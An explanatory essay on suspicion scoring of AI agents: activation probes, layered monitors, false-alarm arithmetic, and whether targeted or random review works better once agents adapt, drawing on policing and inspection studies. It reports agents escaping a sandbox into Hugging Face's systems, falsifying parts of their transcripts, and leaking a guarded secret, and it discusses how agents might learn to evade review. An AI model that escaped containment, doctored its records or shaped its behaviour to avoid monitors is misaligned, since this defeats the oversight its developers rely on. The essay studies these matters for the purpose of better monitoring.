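# Suspicion scoring of AI agents and the adaptation it invites

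## How AI agents are scored and which actions get reviewed

Suspicion scoring is a way of supervising AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction. A second program, the monitor, examines what an agent does and scores how likely each action is to be a violation, meaning something the agent's developer or user has forbidden or would forbid. High-scoring actions get a closer, more expensive review, while most others are not checked again.

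Developers work this way because agents produce far more than people can read. Police forces, tax authorities and safety regulators can also check only a fraction of what they are responsible for, and they have argued for decades over whether to check where they expect violations or to choose at random. Much of that argument is about adaptation, since people may change what they do once they learn where the checks fall. AI agents may also change their behavior if they learn which actions get reviewed.

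### What an agent does and what a monitor reads

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software treats some of its output as commands. For example, the model might write a request to open a file. The software opens the file and adds the contents to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Each request is one action. Fixing a fault in a company's code can take hundreds of actions, and the software keeps a transcript of the instructions, requests and results.

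AI developers use their own agents heavily, and these agents may have access to the company's code and research systems. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has been studying how outsiders might check the supervision of such agents. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), which is part of that work, AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside these companies, and developers often use their own internal models as the monitors.

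The simplest thing for a monitor to read is the list of an agent's actions, but that list is often a poor guide to why the agent took them. A command that copies a customer database looks the same whether the agent is making a backup its user wanted or taking data without permission. So monitors usually also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, call this an important part of the company's safety strategy because it lets staff catch misbehaviour in the reasoning, "rather than relying only on actions or final responses". They add that it may help explain a model's goals and its reasons for acting.

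An agent writes its own reasoning, so a monitor that reads nothing else depends on evidence that the agent can sometimes alter. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and from the safety lab Redwood Research then worked through about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of the changes it found were minor, which leaves most of the record usable, though METR could not rule out having missed better falsifications.

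A developer can also look past the text. As a model processes words, each of its internal layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and these carry information that may never reach the page. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard way to use them, a linear probe. Researchers collect examples that they have already labelled as good or bad, record the activations at one layer for each example, and fit a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, to tell the two groups apart. If x is the list of activations, the probe's score is

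s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b. The result always lies between 0 and 1. A high score means that the activations resemble those recorded on the bad examples.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little compute. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds one weighted sum, while a second language model would have to read the whole transcript. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, reviewing papers from January 2026, reports that probes can be robust enough for real use while using orders of magnitude less compute than language-model classifiers. To stop people from misusing their models, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run a probe first and pass doubtful cases to a larger model.

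*Rogue AI agents*, a post on monitoring from the customer's side, points out that a business using a closed model can see the model's outputs, tool calls and logs but generally not its activations, so it has to trust the provider to monitor those. With an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, the business can train its own probes.

### From a score to a review

An action is usually flagged for review if its suspicion score exceeds a set threshold. The reviewer may be a stronger AI model or a person. A reviewer who thinks the case is serious can escalate it to someone with more time or authority. As a last step, a security team may shut the agent down.

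A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation only if the developer has calibrated the monitor, meaning checked that about 80 in every 100 actions with that score turn out to be violations. Developers can decide what to review first without calibration, because they only need the ranking, but calibration matters a great deal for deciding where to stop. If a review costs $20 and catching a violation saves $10,000 on average, a review is worth its cost whenever the true chance of a violation exceeds 20/10,000, or 0.2%, a much lower threshold than most people would guess.

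Whether to check an action before or after it takes effect is a separate decision. A check beforehand can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it and every false alarm delays legitimate work, so such checks have to be fast or limited to a few dangerous kinds of action. A check afterwards can be slow and thorough without delaying the agent, but it comes too late to stop the action. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accordingly lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate defences, alongside training models to behave well and confining them in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from everything else.

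As of March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed each session after it ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the monitor used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to examine the agent's tool use and reasoning, then sent suspicious cases to people. A summary of the same announcement, *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, puts the delay at no more than 30 minutes after a session's completion.

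Reviewing an agent's actions after the fact can still help prevent serious harm, because such harm tends to take many steps. A review that comes too late to stop the tenth step may still come well before the five-hundredth.

### Why most alarms are false

Because violations are rare, even a good monitor can flag mostly innocent actions. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 actions are violations, which makes the base rate (the share of all actions that are violations) 0.01%. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm, meaning a flag on an innocent action, for 1% of the rest. It then flags 90 violations and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent actions. Of the roughly 10,089 actions sent for review, about 0.9%, or one in 112, are violations. This percentage is the hit rate (the share of reviews that find a violation).

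In general, if p is the base rate, d the share of violations that the monitor catches and f the share of innocent actions that it flags, then

hit rate = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so the hit rate is close to p × d/f. Improving d from 90% to 100% raises the hit rate only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting f by a factor of ten instead raises it to 8.3%. For rare violations, the false-alarm rate largely determines whether reviewers can keep up with the flagged actions.

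A developer can trade one against the other by moving the threshold. The middle row below repeats the example. The other figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that any real monitor would produce.

| Threshold | Violations caught (of 100) | False-alarm rate | Actions flagged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 5% | 50,093 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 90 | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| High | 70 | 0.1% | 1,070 | 6.5% |

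At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 21 forty-hour weeks to review the flags in the middle row, and few people stay attentive through a hundred consecutive false alarms. The high threshold cuts the review time to a little over two weeks, but 30 violations go unflagged.

The other remedy is to add a second monitor. Suppose a slower and better-informed reviewer checks the 10,089 flagged actions, and it also catches 90% of violations and raises false alarms on 1% of innocent actions. It keeps 81 of the 90 real violations and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so a person now has 181 cases to look at, and 45% of them are real. A larger share of the second monitor's flags are correct, even though it is no more accurate than the first in this example, because violations are 89 times as common among the actions it checks as among all actions.

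The calculation assumes that the monitors make mistakes independently, but two models that read the same transcript may well flag the same innocent actions and miss the same violations. Misses also accumulate, since a later stage can drop a case that an earlier one correctly flagged. If each of four stages passes on 90% of the real violations it receives, only about 66% get through all four. For 90% to get through, each stage would have to pass on about 97.4%.

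Real-world base rates are hard to find. According to the summary of OpenAI's March 2026 announcement, about 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity and called for human review. That gives a rough idea of the review workload, but the number of actual violations may be much smaller.

### OpenAI's layers in October 2026

By the autumn OpenAI had built a system with more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes automatic layers numbered 0 to 3, followed by human responders. The stated aim is for the responders to step in before an incident escalates.

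Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are classifiers that work on a model's internal numbers and take little compute to run. The actions they flag go to layer 1, an AI model that reviews them. Layer 1 also reviews a random 5% of the actions that the probes did not flag, so the company can see some of what the probes miss.

Reviewing 5% of the unflagged actions is more work than it sounds. If the probes performed like the monitor in the worked example, they would leave 989,911 actions unflagged, ten of them violations. A 5% sample would be about 49,500 actions, nearly five times as many as the probes had flagged. A developer can afford to review that many only because a machine does the reviewing at this layer. The sample would contain half a violation on average, so reviewing it contributes little directly to catching violations.

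Layer 2 is an investigative agent, which can take steps of its own to find out more, whereas a reviewer judges only the material it receives. Layer 3 is automated investigation, the last machine stage before the case reaches people. The layers are in this order because violations are rare. The test that uses the fewest resources runs on the most actions, and each more demanding test runs on a smaller set with a higher share of real violations.

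OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic from its internal agents, and commissions red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. On the recorded incidents, the detection rate was 79.6%, 90.3% or 91.4%, depending on which of three urgency levels was tested.

Those figures are decent for behaviour this varied, and they are more informative than the evidence the company offered in the spring. According to the summary of the March announcement, the monitor had flagged every interaction that staff reported through formal channels, along with others they had not reported. That was an easy test, because employees mostly report what is obvious. Recorded incidents are a harder test, but they too include only what somebody or something has noticed. The monitor's detection rate for violations that nobody has noticed could be much lower. Simulated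 attacks avoid this problem to the extent that they resemble what an agent would really do.

A detection rate is also only part of what a developer would want to know. In the proposal by monika_j and Hobbhahn, it is one of six claims for an evaluator to test. Two others are coverage, meaning whether monitors run everywhere that agents do, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. Trust is a concern when the monitor and the agent come from the same family of models, because they may share the same faults.

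The Hugging Face incident in July was a failure of coverage. OpenAI's technical report says the company was testing the hacking skills of a highly capable research model and a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests ran in a sandbox with certain safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and intruded on both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes this as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. There had been signs as early as May, when agents in the same environment behaved unexpectedly, according to the report.

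In a passage that Henry quotes, OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitor it has deployed since the episode would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Prompt review of the early steps, even after they had happened, would have left people a day to intervene, so the monitor would not have needed to block actions in advance.

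Henry describes hearing the physicist Barak Shoshany cite the incident as proof that containment and monitoring are "disproven", and replies that the incident did not test monitoring, since it was not running. Henry is right on that narrow point, but the replay deserves some caution. OpenAI ran it on its own product, when everyone already knew what the agents had done. The transcripts also come from agents that were working without that monitor, so although the replay shows that the trail they left was easy enough to read, it cannot show whether they would have left the same trail with the monitor switched on.

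*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that in a three-week test, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research found a number of new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. They tested the system as it stood on 21 July 2026, before changes that were already under way. OpenAI's October page also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade. That incentive is the reason to keep a monitor's verdicts out of the rewards used to train a model.

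### Checking by class or by lot

Sorting cases by statistics is much older than AI. A car insurer charges a nineteen-year-old more because drivers of that age crash more often, though it knows nothing about how that particular person drives. The wider practice of using statistics about a class to decide whom to check is called actuarial profiling, after actuaries, the statisticians of the insurance trade. Tax authorities do this when they audit cash businesses more often than salaried workers, as do customs services when they open more parcels from some ports than from others.

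Suspicion scoring relies partly on statistics about similar cases. A probe's weights come from labelled examples, so its score measures how closely an action resembles past violations. A rule that gives extra attention to long-running jobs, or to agents that hold passwords, profiles by class. A reviewer that finds a written plan to break a rule has better evidence, because the plan bears directly on that case. Most monitors use both kinds of evidence. Either way, a developer who reviews only actions that score above a threshold has chosen to leave the rest unexamined.

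Suppose reviewers have time to check about 10,000 of the million actions in the example. With targeted checking, they review the actions with the highest predicted risk and find 90 violations. With random checking, every action has the same chance of being reviewed, about 1%, and they find one violation.

The figure of 90, however, assumes that violations keep looking the way they did when the developer built the monitor. Ten already look different, and nobody reviews them. If an agent's habits changed so that the ten became fifty, reviewers who choose actions by score would find fewer violations, and they couldn't tell from their results whether the agent had improved or had become harder to spot. Reviewers who choose actions at random would have the same chance as before of finding each violation, whatever its score. But they would miss most of the violations that scoring would find today,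 and whether random review is worth that loss depends heavily on how much agents change in response to being checked.

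## The case for checking where predicted risk is highest

The case for targeted checking starts with the finding that reviewers caught 90 violations when they chose what to review by suspicion score and one when they chose at random. Reviews are scarce, and violations are rare and unevenly spread, so it makes sense to check where they are concentrated.

Catching a violation is also useful even if it doesn't discourage other agents. If a reviewer catches an agent partway through copying a customer database, the security team can stop the job, cancel the password it was using and delete the copy. Targeting also reduces the number of innocent actions reviewers open. For each violation they find, they open about 111 innocent actions when they follow the scores, compared with about 10,000 when they choose at random. Any of those reviews might expose a user's private files to a stranger.

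### The best order when nobody reacts

Suppose that agents would behave the same way whatever reviewers did. There is then a best order in which to review their actions, which follows from a result that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. Reviewers should rank actions by likelihood ratio, meaning how much likelier the evidence is under a violation than under innocent work:

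likelihood ratio = P(evidence | violation) / P(evidence | innocent work)

If 30% of violations but only 0.1% of innocent actions get a score of 0.9, a violation is 300 times as likely as an innocent action to get that score. Reviewers start with the actions whose scores have the highest ratio and work down until the review budget runs out.

No other order does better, because any plan that departs from the ranking can be improved by swapping which actions are reviewed. Suppose one group of actions has a ratio of 50 and includes 1% of all innocent actions. By the definition of the ratio, it includes 50% of all violations. A second group with a ratio of 5 and the same share of innocent actions includes only 5% of violations. Both groups take almost the same time to review, because nearly every action in them is innocent. A developer who reviews the second group and skips the first could swap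 them and catch another 45% of all violations with almost no extra review time.

To estimate how likely a violation is, the developer multiplies the ratio by the starting odds, which are the odds of a violation before anyone looked at the evidence. With one violation in 10,000 actions, a ratio of 300 gives odds of about 3 in 100, so even an action this suspicious is probably innocent. The starting odds can differ between classes. If agents that hold passwords commit violations five times as often as others, their actions start with five times the odds, and reviewers should check them sooner. If some violations would do more damage than others, the developer can weight the chance of a violation by the likely harm.

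In 2025, researchers applied the rule to a developer who has two monitors and a single budget. Their example pairs a linear probe, which costs a millionth of a dollar per output, with a second monitor that costs $1. A review costs about $20, and the developer can spend $1 on the average innocent output. They solved the problem backwards:

1. They fixed a rule for when to call the second monitor, which settled what evidence reviewers would have and how much money remained.
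2. They estimated the likelihood ratio for each combination of scores from labelled examples, then set the threshold for review so that it used up the remaining money.
3. They had a computer repeat this for many possible calling rules and kept the one that caught the most violations.

The winning rule called the second monitor only when the probe's score fell in a middle band. Outputs with very high scores went straight to review and those with low scores got no further checks, because a second opinion on either was unlikely to be worth the dollar it cost. The middle band included 19.6% of innocent outputs, which left about 80 cents per innocent output for reviews, enough to review 4% of them. The combination caught 93.7% of violations.

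The developer doesn't know the true ratios, though, and has to estimate them from examples. Sometimes the estimates rank a moderately high score above a higher one, which may be a real pattern or an accident of the sample. When the researchers smoothed the estimates in their example to remove these reversals, the share of violations caught fell only from 93.79% to 93.19%. That loss seems worth accepting, because an accidental gap near the top of the scale would leave some very suspicious actions unreviewed.

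### Equal hit rates on a Maryland highway

A developer who follows the ranking should also be able to check afterwards whether reviewers spent their time in the right places. Economists have devised such a test for police searches.

Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, modelled officers who want to find drugs in as many cars as possible, less the cost of searching. Drivers in the model know roughly how likely a search is and decide whether to carry drugs. If a driver gains u from carrying drugs without a search, loses j if an officer finds them, and faces a chance γ of a search, carrying pays whenever

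(1 − γ)u − γj > 0

The driver is indifferent between carrying and not carrying when the search rate is γ = u/(u + j). Suppose that any driver who is caught loses j = 900, while carrying undetected is worth u = 100 to drivers in one group and u = 300 to drivers in another. The first group is indifferent at a search rate of 10%, and the second at 25%.

Officers search a group more when its share of guilty drivers is high enough to justify the effort. More searches make carrying contraband less attractive, so the share falls. The process settles when every group has the same share of guilty drivers, just high enough to make a search worthwhile. Officers may then search one group far more than another, but the hit rates for both groups will be equal. If a group has a lower hit rate than the rest, officers are searching it more than the finds justify, out of prejudice or by mistake. An analyst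 can run this test without knowing everything the officers saw.

The Maryland State Police agreed to record its searches as part of a lawsuit settlement, and the records cover 1,590 searches on the I-95 highway between January 1995 and January 1999. Black drivers accounted for 63.4% of them, although an earlier traffic study had put their share of drivers on the road at 18%. In a revised analysis of almost the same records, Knowles and colleagues reported that officers found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). These hit rates do not show the plain discrimination that the usual comparison of searches with population suggests. For Hispanic drivers the hit rate was only 11%, from 97 searches, which under the model implies that officers were searching them too much.

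It is less clear how much equal hit rates prove. A later extension of the model allows for offenders whom the police never see and for offences of differing severity. Under that extension, the Maryland figures are compatible with prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in the other direction. Feigenberg and Miller studied stops by Texas highway troopers in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs*. The troopers searched Black and Hispanic motorists more than twice as often as white motorists, with similar hit rates for each group. Troopers' search rates were unrelated to their hit rates. Feigenberg and Miller conclude that troopers could find more contraband by searching every group at the same rate, without making more searches in total.

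A developer can use the same test with one adjustment. In the Maryland model, the drivers' response brings the average hit rates together. If agents do not respond, the averages can differ even when reviewers have chosen perfectly, because some classes of action contain more obvious violations. In that case, the developer should compare the least suspicious actions that reviewers examined in each class. If one in 50 of those is a violation among file transfers and one in 1,000 among web searches, the developer should move some reviews from web searches to file transfers.

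### What happened when inspectors and police used predictions

New York City's building inspections are the best-known success of targeting. Some landlords there illegally divide apartments into small, crowded units that are prone to deadly fires. The city receives more than 20,000 complaints a year about suspected cases, and only about 8% turn out to be high-risk. Michael Flowers, who led the mayor's data team, had analysts compare past violations with other city records. Unpaid property taxes and foreclosure filings were among the most useful predictors. Flowers reported in the White House's *Efficiency through Strategic Data Analysis* (2012) that the rate at which inspectors ordered people out of these buildings rose from 13% to 70% with no increase in the operating budget.

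Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, cite the case as a five-fold improvement. They also quote an account in which the inspectors had previously followed up the complaints they thought most serious. If so, the 13% reflects experienced judgement, and the model beat a much stronger baseline than random selection.

However, the gain was mostly in speed. In *Beyond Open Data*, a chapter of *Beyond Transparency*, Flowers explains that inspectors eventually visit every complaint, so the ranking does not change how many dangerous buildings they find. The 70% can therefore describe only visits near the front of the queue. People living in a firetrap still benefit greatly if inspectors arrive three days after a complaint instead of thirty. Developers who monitor AI agents seldom have time to review the whole queue, so the ranking usually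 determines whether anyone reviews an action at all.

Better access to buildings may also explain part of the rise. According to the Habitat Group, a New York housing publisher, the city sent joint teams from the Fire and Buildings Departments to high-risk complaints within 48 hours. Buildings inspectors had been getting inside only about half the time, and the city expected the joint teams to do better. If the original 13% counted visits where nobody opened the door, perfect access could have doubled it to 26% without any ranking. Even then, the ranking could account for most of the rise, but Flowers reports no comparison group that would confirm this. The method also depends on complaints. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings’ Enforcement* found that the department relies almost exclusively on complaints to the city's 311 line, so a dangerous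 building that nobody reports may never enter the ranking.

Police forecasting has had more rigorous tests. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, used a program adapted from earthquake forecasting. It divides a district into boxes 150 metres square and estimates the current risk in each one as

risk = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

where μ is the box's long-run crime rate and the sum runs over its past crimes. The time since each crime is t, θ is the number of further crimes that one crime tends to trigger, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The program and a police analyst each picked twenty boxes per shift. For the first test, the researchers counted how much crime fell inside boxes that officers had not been told to patrol. The figures for random boxes show how much a lottery would have captured.

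| Police division | Program's boxes | Analyst's boxes | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Prediction and the analysts both beat a lottery. Prediction does so by a factor of nearly five in Los Angeles and by much more in Kent, where the divisions are large and most of the land has little crime.

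A trial in three Los Angeles divisions tested whether sending officers to the boxes reduces crime. Over a total of 510 days, a random draw decided whether officers got the program's map or the analyst's. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. With the program's map, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4%. With the analyst's map, the estimated effect was less than half as large and could have been zero.

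The 7.4% figure deserves less confidence than the accuracy figures. The trial assigned maps at random, but not patrol time. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and they probably had less free time on days with a lot of crime, which would make patrols look more effective than they are. The difference between the two maps' estimated effects is also smaller than its margin of error. In the Southwest division, the program's boxes contained under 5% of crime to begin with, so a 7.4% fall would require patrols to prevent a good deal of crime outside the boxes. That is possible, since a burglar who sees a patrol car may give up for the day, but the trial did not measure it directly. Two of the seven researchers had founded PredPol, a company that sells these forecasts, and three others were on its advisory board.

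*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) avoids the problem of patrol time by using a change in one police force's forecasts. The American force, which served more than a million residents, used PredPol's software to select the 24 riskiest boxes in each district for officers to patrol on every shift. In November 2019 the force added two kinds of burglary to the forecast, which changed the selection. The software kept calculating the old selection without showing it to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were given before the change with similar boxes that they would have been given after it under the old forecast.

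Algorithm-directed patrols prevented about 3 serious crimes for every 1,000 boxes. At 24 boxes a shift, that is about one crime per district every two weeks. Jabri found no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring boxes. But the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests for serious violent crime and in traffic incidents, a harm of targeting people that a count of prevented crimes leaves out.

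Other trials suggest that the effect is small or absent. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Youngsub Lee of University College London described a review of 161 studies, only six of which were randomised field tests of predictions. Their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one. A trial in Philadelphia found 31% less property crime where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but Jerry Ratcliffe, one of the researchers, pointed out that this amounted to three fewer crimes in three months. A good forecast of where crime will happen helps only if officers can act on it when they get there. Developers are better placed to act, because they can stop an agent's job outright.

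The most direct evidence on random checks comes from Gujarat, India, where a state regulator inspects factories for pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the regulator doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants. According to the research network J-PAL, the experiment allocated the added visits within that group by lot, so the regulator could not choose which plants received them. Compliance improved only slightly, and the added visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

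When the regulator used its own judgement, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to fit a model of the regulator and the plants, then simulated other ways of assigning inspections. Visits that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants. This suggests that a weak signal can be much better than none, which is encouraging for anyone who doubts that monitors are good enough to guide reviews.

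The experiment added random visits to a system in which the regulator was already visiting the worst plants, so inspectors had less left to find on the extra visits. It did not compare random inspection with targeted inspection. The three-to-one figure comes from the simulation and depends on the model's accuracy. Still, doubling the inspections produced only a small gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more checking works well regardless of where it is done.

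### Forecasting what an agent is about to do

A reviewer of AI agents would ideally know which action is about to go wrong. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested whether a monitor can predict this. In each trial, one agent had access to a secret that its operator had told it never to share, and a second agent asked for it repeatedly, for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused for a while and then gave in. A linear probe read the first agent's activations just before each reply.

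With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as the first agent, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks, or 82%, at a threshold chosen to flag 5% of harmless calls (a call is one request to the model). A commercial text monitor not trained on the task caught 26% at a similar flag rate. Most of the probe's lead came from training, since a simple classifier that counts words ranked the calls almost as well after training on the same labelled examples. Developers without access to an agent's activations could therefore get much of the benefit by training a classifier on text.

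Of the calls the probe flagged, 24% were real leaks. That hit rate is high compared with the earlier examples, but leaks were common in this test, at about 2% of calls. If one call in 10,000 were a leak, the same probe would have a hit rate of about 0.15%.

The forecasts also came very late. When Raghav trained the probe to predict whether an agent would leak at any point in the trial, it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.67 for leaks in the current round or the next. A developer could use such a probe to choose which call to hold for review, but it would barely help them choose which agents to watch.

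Stopping an agent at its first flag would also have interrupted 59% of the trials in which it never gave the secret away. A threshold strict enough to interrupt only one in 20 of those trials caught only 26% of the trials with a leak. The probe also flagged nearly every disclosure that came right after the agent had read the secret, including those that the rules allowed. It appears to detect that an agent is about to reveal something, but to be much less sensitive to whether the rules allow it. Sending flagged calls to a reviewer who knows the rules makes more sense than letting the probe halt agents by itself.

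### The assumption that agents stay the same

Like the figure of 90, the ranking by likelihood ratio holds good only while violations keep looking as they did in the developer's examples.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from places where people could not easily adapt to avoid checks. A landlord who wanted to drop down New York's list would first have had to learn what counted, and then might have had to pay off back taxes or settle with a bank. The Los Angeles trials lasted less than eight months in any division, and officers used the program's map on only about half of the days, so burglars had little opportunity to learn a pattern. Factories in Gujarat could respond to inspections by polluting less, but they could not easily pass themselves off as different factories.

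Models that let people respond to checks are less favourable to targeting. Drivers in the Maryland model react to searches, and Knowles and colleagues show that making officers ignore race could in some circumstances make drug enforcement more effective. Officers who maximise their finds would still choose to use race. Che and colleagues model a checker who relies on past detections and gives no weight to what further checks might reveal. In the long run, that checker does no better than one who ignores the data.

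An AI agent could probably change its actions and written reasoning more easily than a landlord could change a tax record. The case for reviewing only the highest scores therefore holds only if agents behave much the same way after those reviews begin.

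## The case for checking at random

The best-known argument for random checking is in *Against Prediction* (2007), a book on American policing and punishment by the law professor Bernard Harcourt. Harcourt opposes using statistics about groups to decide whom the police search, how long a sentence should be or who gets parole. Some of his objections are about fairness, but the one that carries over most easily to AI agents is that total offending may go up if police concentrate on the people most likely to offend.

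### Successful searches and total crime

Harcourt accepts that profiling catches more offenders at first. Harcourt's *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (2006) discusses proposals to single out young Muslim men for searches in the New York subway. In it, Harcourt calls the early gain an "iron law of probabilities", since officers who search a higher-offending group will find more offenders for the same effort. Each catch also stops that offence and keeps the offender from committing another. When offences are very rare, though, even the early gain may never appear, because people planning one have time to learn about the searches and work around them.

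With a fixed number of officers, more searches of one group mean fewer searches of everyone else. In the mid-1990s the US tax authorities singled out drywall contractors and car dealers for audits. Harcourt would expect those trades to cheat less as a result, and accountants and bankers to cheat a little more once they realised that auditors were busy elsewhere. Whether total cheating rises or falls depends on how much each group's violation rate falls when the chance of a check rises, which economists call elasticity.

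If the group that police search more responds less to policing, its offending may fall by less than everyone else's rises. Harcourt sees no reason to assume that the groups respond equally, because whatever makes one group offend more could also make it harder to deter. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the review *Harcourt contra divinationem*, gives the example of a group with few lawful ways to earn money. Similarly, an AI agent that breaks a rule because it can't finish its task any other way may be harder to deter than one that does so to save a few steps. That is only a guess, and the opposite is also possible, since agents doing obviously risky work might be the most alert to whether anyone is checking.

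In one of Harcourt's invented examples, police first search two groups at the same rate, and average offending is 1.15 per 100 million people. They then shift searches towards the higher-offending group until both groups offend at the same rate. That rate is 1.3, above the old average, because the lower-offending group is more responsive to searches and its offending rises quickly as police search it less.

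Harcourt's example is a problem for the test that Knowles and colleagues applied to the Maryland searches. Their model treats equal hit rates as a sign that officers are searching the right people, but in Harcourt's example the hit rates become equal just when offending has gone up. Katherine Barnes, a law professor and statistician, explains the conflict in *Against Judgment*, her review of Harcourt's book (Barnes, 2008). Officers in the Maryland model aim to make as many successful searches as possible, not to reduce crime. Few people would call a high hit rate the purpose of a police force, but hit rates are much easier to measure than the crime that searches prevent.

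### A worked example with agent actions

Consider a developer who can review 50,000 of an agent fleet's 1,000,000 actions. A monitor has put 100,000 of them in a suspicious class, where 2% would be violations if nobody reviewed anything. The other 900,000 are in an ordinary class, where the baseline rate is 0.5%. (These rates are much higher than those in the earlier examples, which keeps the arithmetic simple.) In each class,

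violation rate = baseline × (1 − a × review rate)

where a is the class's responsiveness. With a = 1, reviewing 10% of a class cuts its violations by 10%. With a = 6, the same reviews cut them by 60%. Let a be 1 for the suspicious class and 6 for the ordinary one, which is the sort of difference that Harcourt has in mind.

| | Same review rate for both classes | Every review on the suspicious class |
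|---|---|---|
| Review rate, suspicious class | 5% | 50% |
| Violations, suspicious class | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Review rate, ordinary class | 5% | 0% |
| Violations, ordinary class | 3,150 | 4,500 |
| Total violations | 5,050 | 5,500 |
| Violations caught | about 252 | 500 |

Targeting nearly doubles the number of catches and raises the hit rate from 0.5% to 1%, so a manager who judged the programme by its catches would call it a success. But the total number of violations rises by 450, because the suspicious class commits 900 fewer while the ordinary class, which nobody is checking, commits 1,350 more.

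The formula also shows what decides the outcome. If a class has N actions and a baseline rate b, and reviewers check R of its actions, then

violations = N × b × (1 − a × R/N) = N × b − a × b × R

Each review therefore prevents a × b violations, which is 0.02 in the suspicious class and 0.03 in the ordinary one, so moving a review from ordinary to suspicious actions adds 0.01 violations on average. The suspicious class has four times the baseline rate, so the two plans tie when the ordinary class is four times as responsive. With a = 4 for the ordinary class, even review leaves 1,900 + 3,600 = 5,500 violations, the same number as targeting. Below 4, targeting leaves fewer violations. If neither class responds, there are 6,500 violations under either plan, and targeting catches 1,000 of them while even review catches 325.

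Shalizi stresses the relative size of the groups as well as their responsiveness, since a small rise in offending among a large majority can add up to a lot of crime. In this formula, size cancels out, because a one-point change in the rate of a class of 900,000 matters nine times as much as in a class of 100,000 but takes nine times as many reviews to bring about. Size would matter if deterrence had diminishing returns, because reviewing half of a small class might then deter hardly more than reviewing a tenth of it.

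If catching a violation undid all its harm, the developer would want to minimise uncaught violations. Spreading review evenly would still do better, leaving about 4,798 violations uncaught rather than 5,000, but the ordinary class would now have to be about five times as responsive for the plans to tie.

The result depends most on the ratio between the two baseline rates. A ratio of four corresponds to a fairly weak suspicion score. In the first worked example of a monitor, about 0.9% of flagged actions were violations, compared with 10 of the 989,911 unflagged ones, a ratio of nearly 900. Unflagged actions would have to be nearly 900 times as responsive before spreading review evenly prevented more violations. Harcourt's subway example has the same difficulty. Its graphs start from offending rates of 1.5 and 1, but elsewhere in the paper Harcourt roughly estimates that the real difference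 between the groups is at least a hundredfold. The formula would then require the rest of the population to be at least a hundred times as responsive, unless terrorist organisations deliberately recruited from it.

So Harcourt's argument is strongest against crude profiles, which separate classes whose violation rates differ by a factor of two or three. It is much weaker against a suspicion score that separates classes with far larger differences, at least for as long as the score can do so. The example also assumes that deterring a violation in one class does not lead to one in the other.

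### Whether a better profile answers the objection

The legal scholar Yoram Margalioth argues in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008), a reply to Harcourt's book, that profiling is always efficient if police implement it properly. On this view, Harcourt's criticism applies to badly designed profiles, since a good one would account for how people respond to policing.

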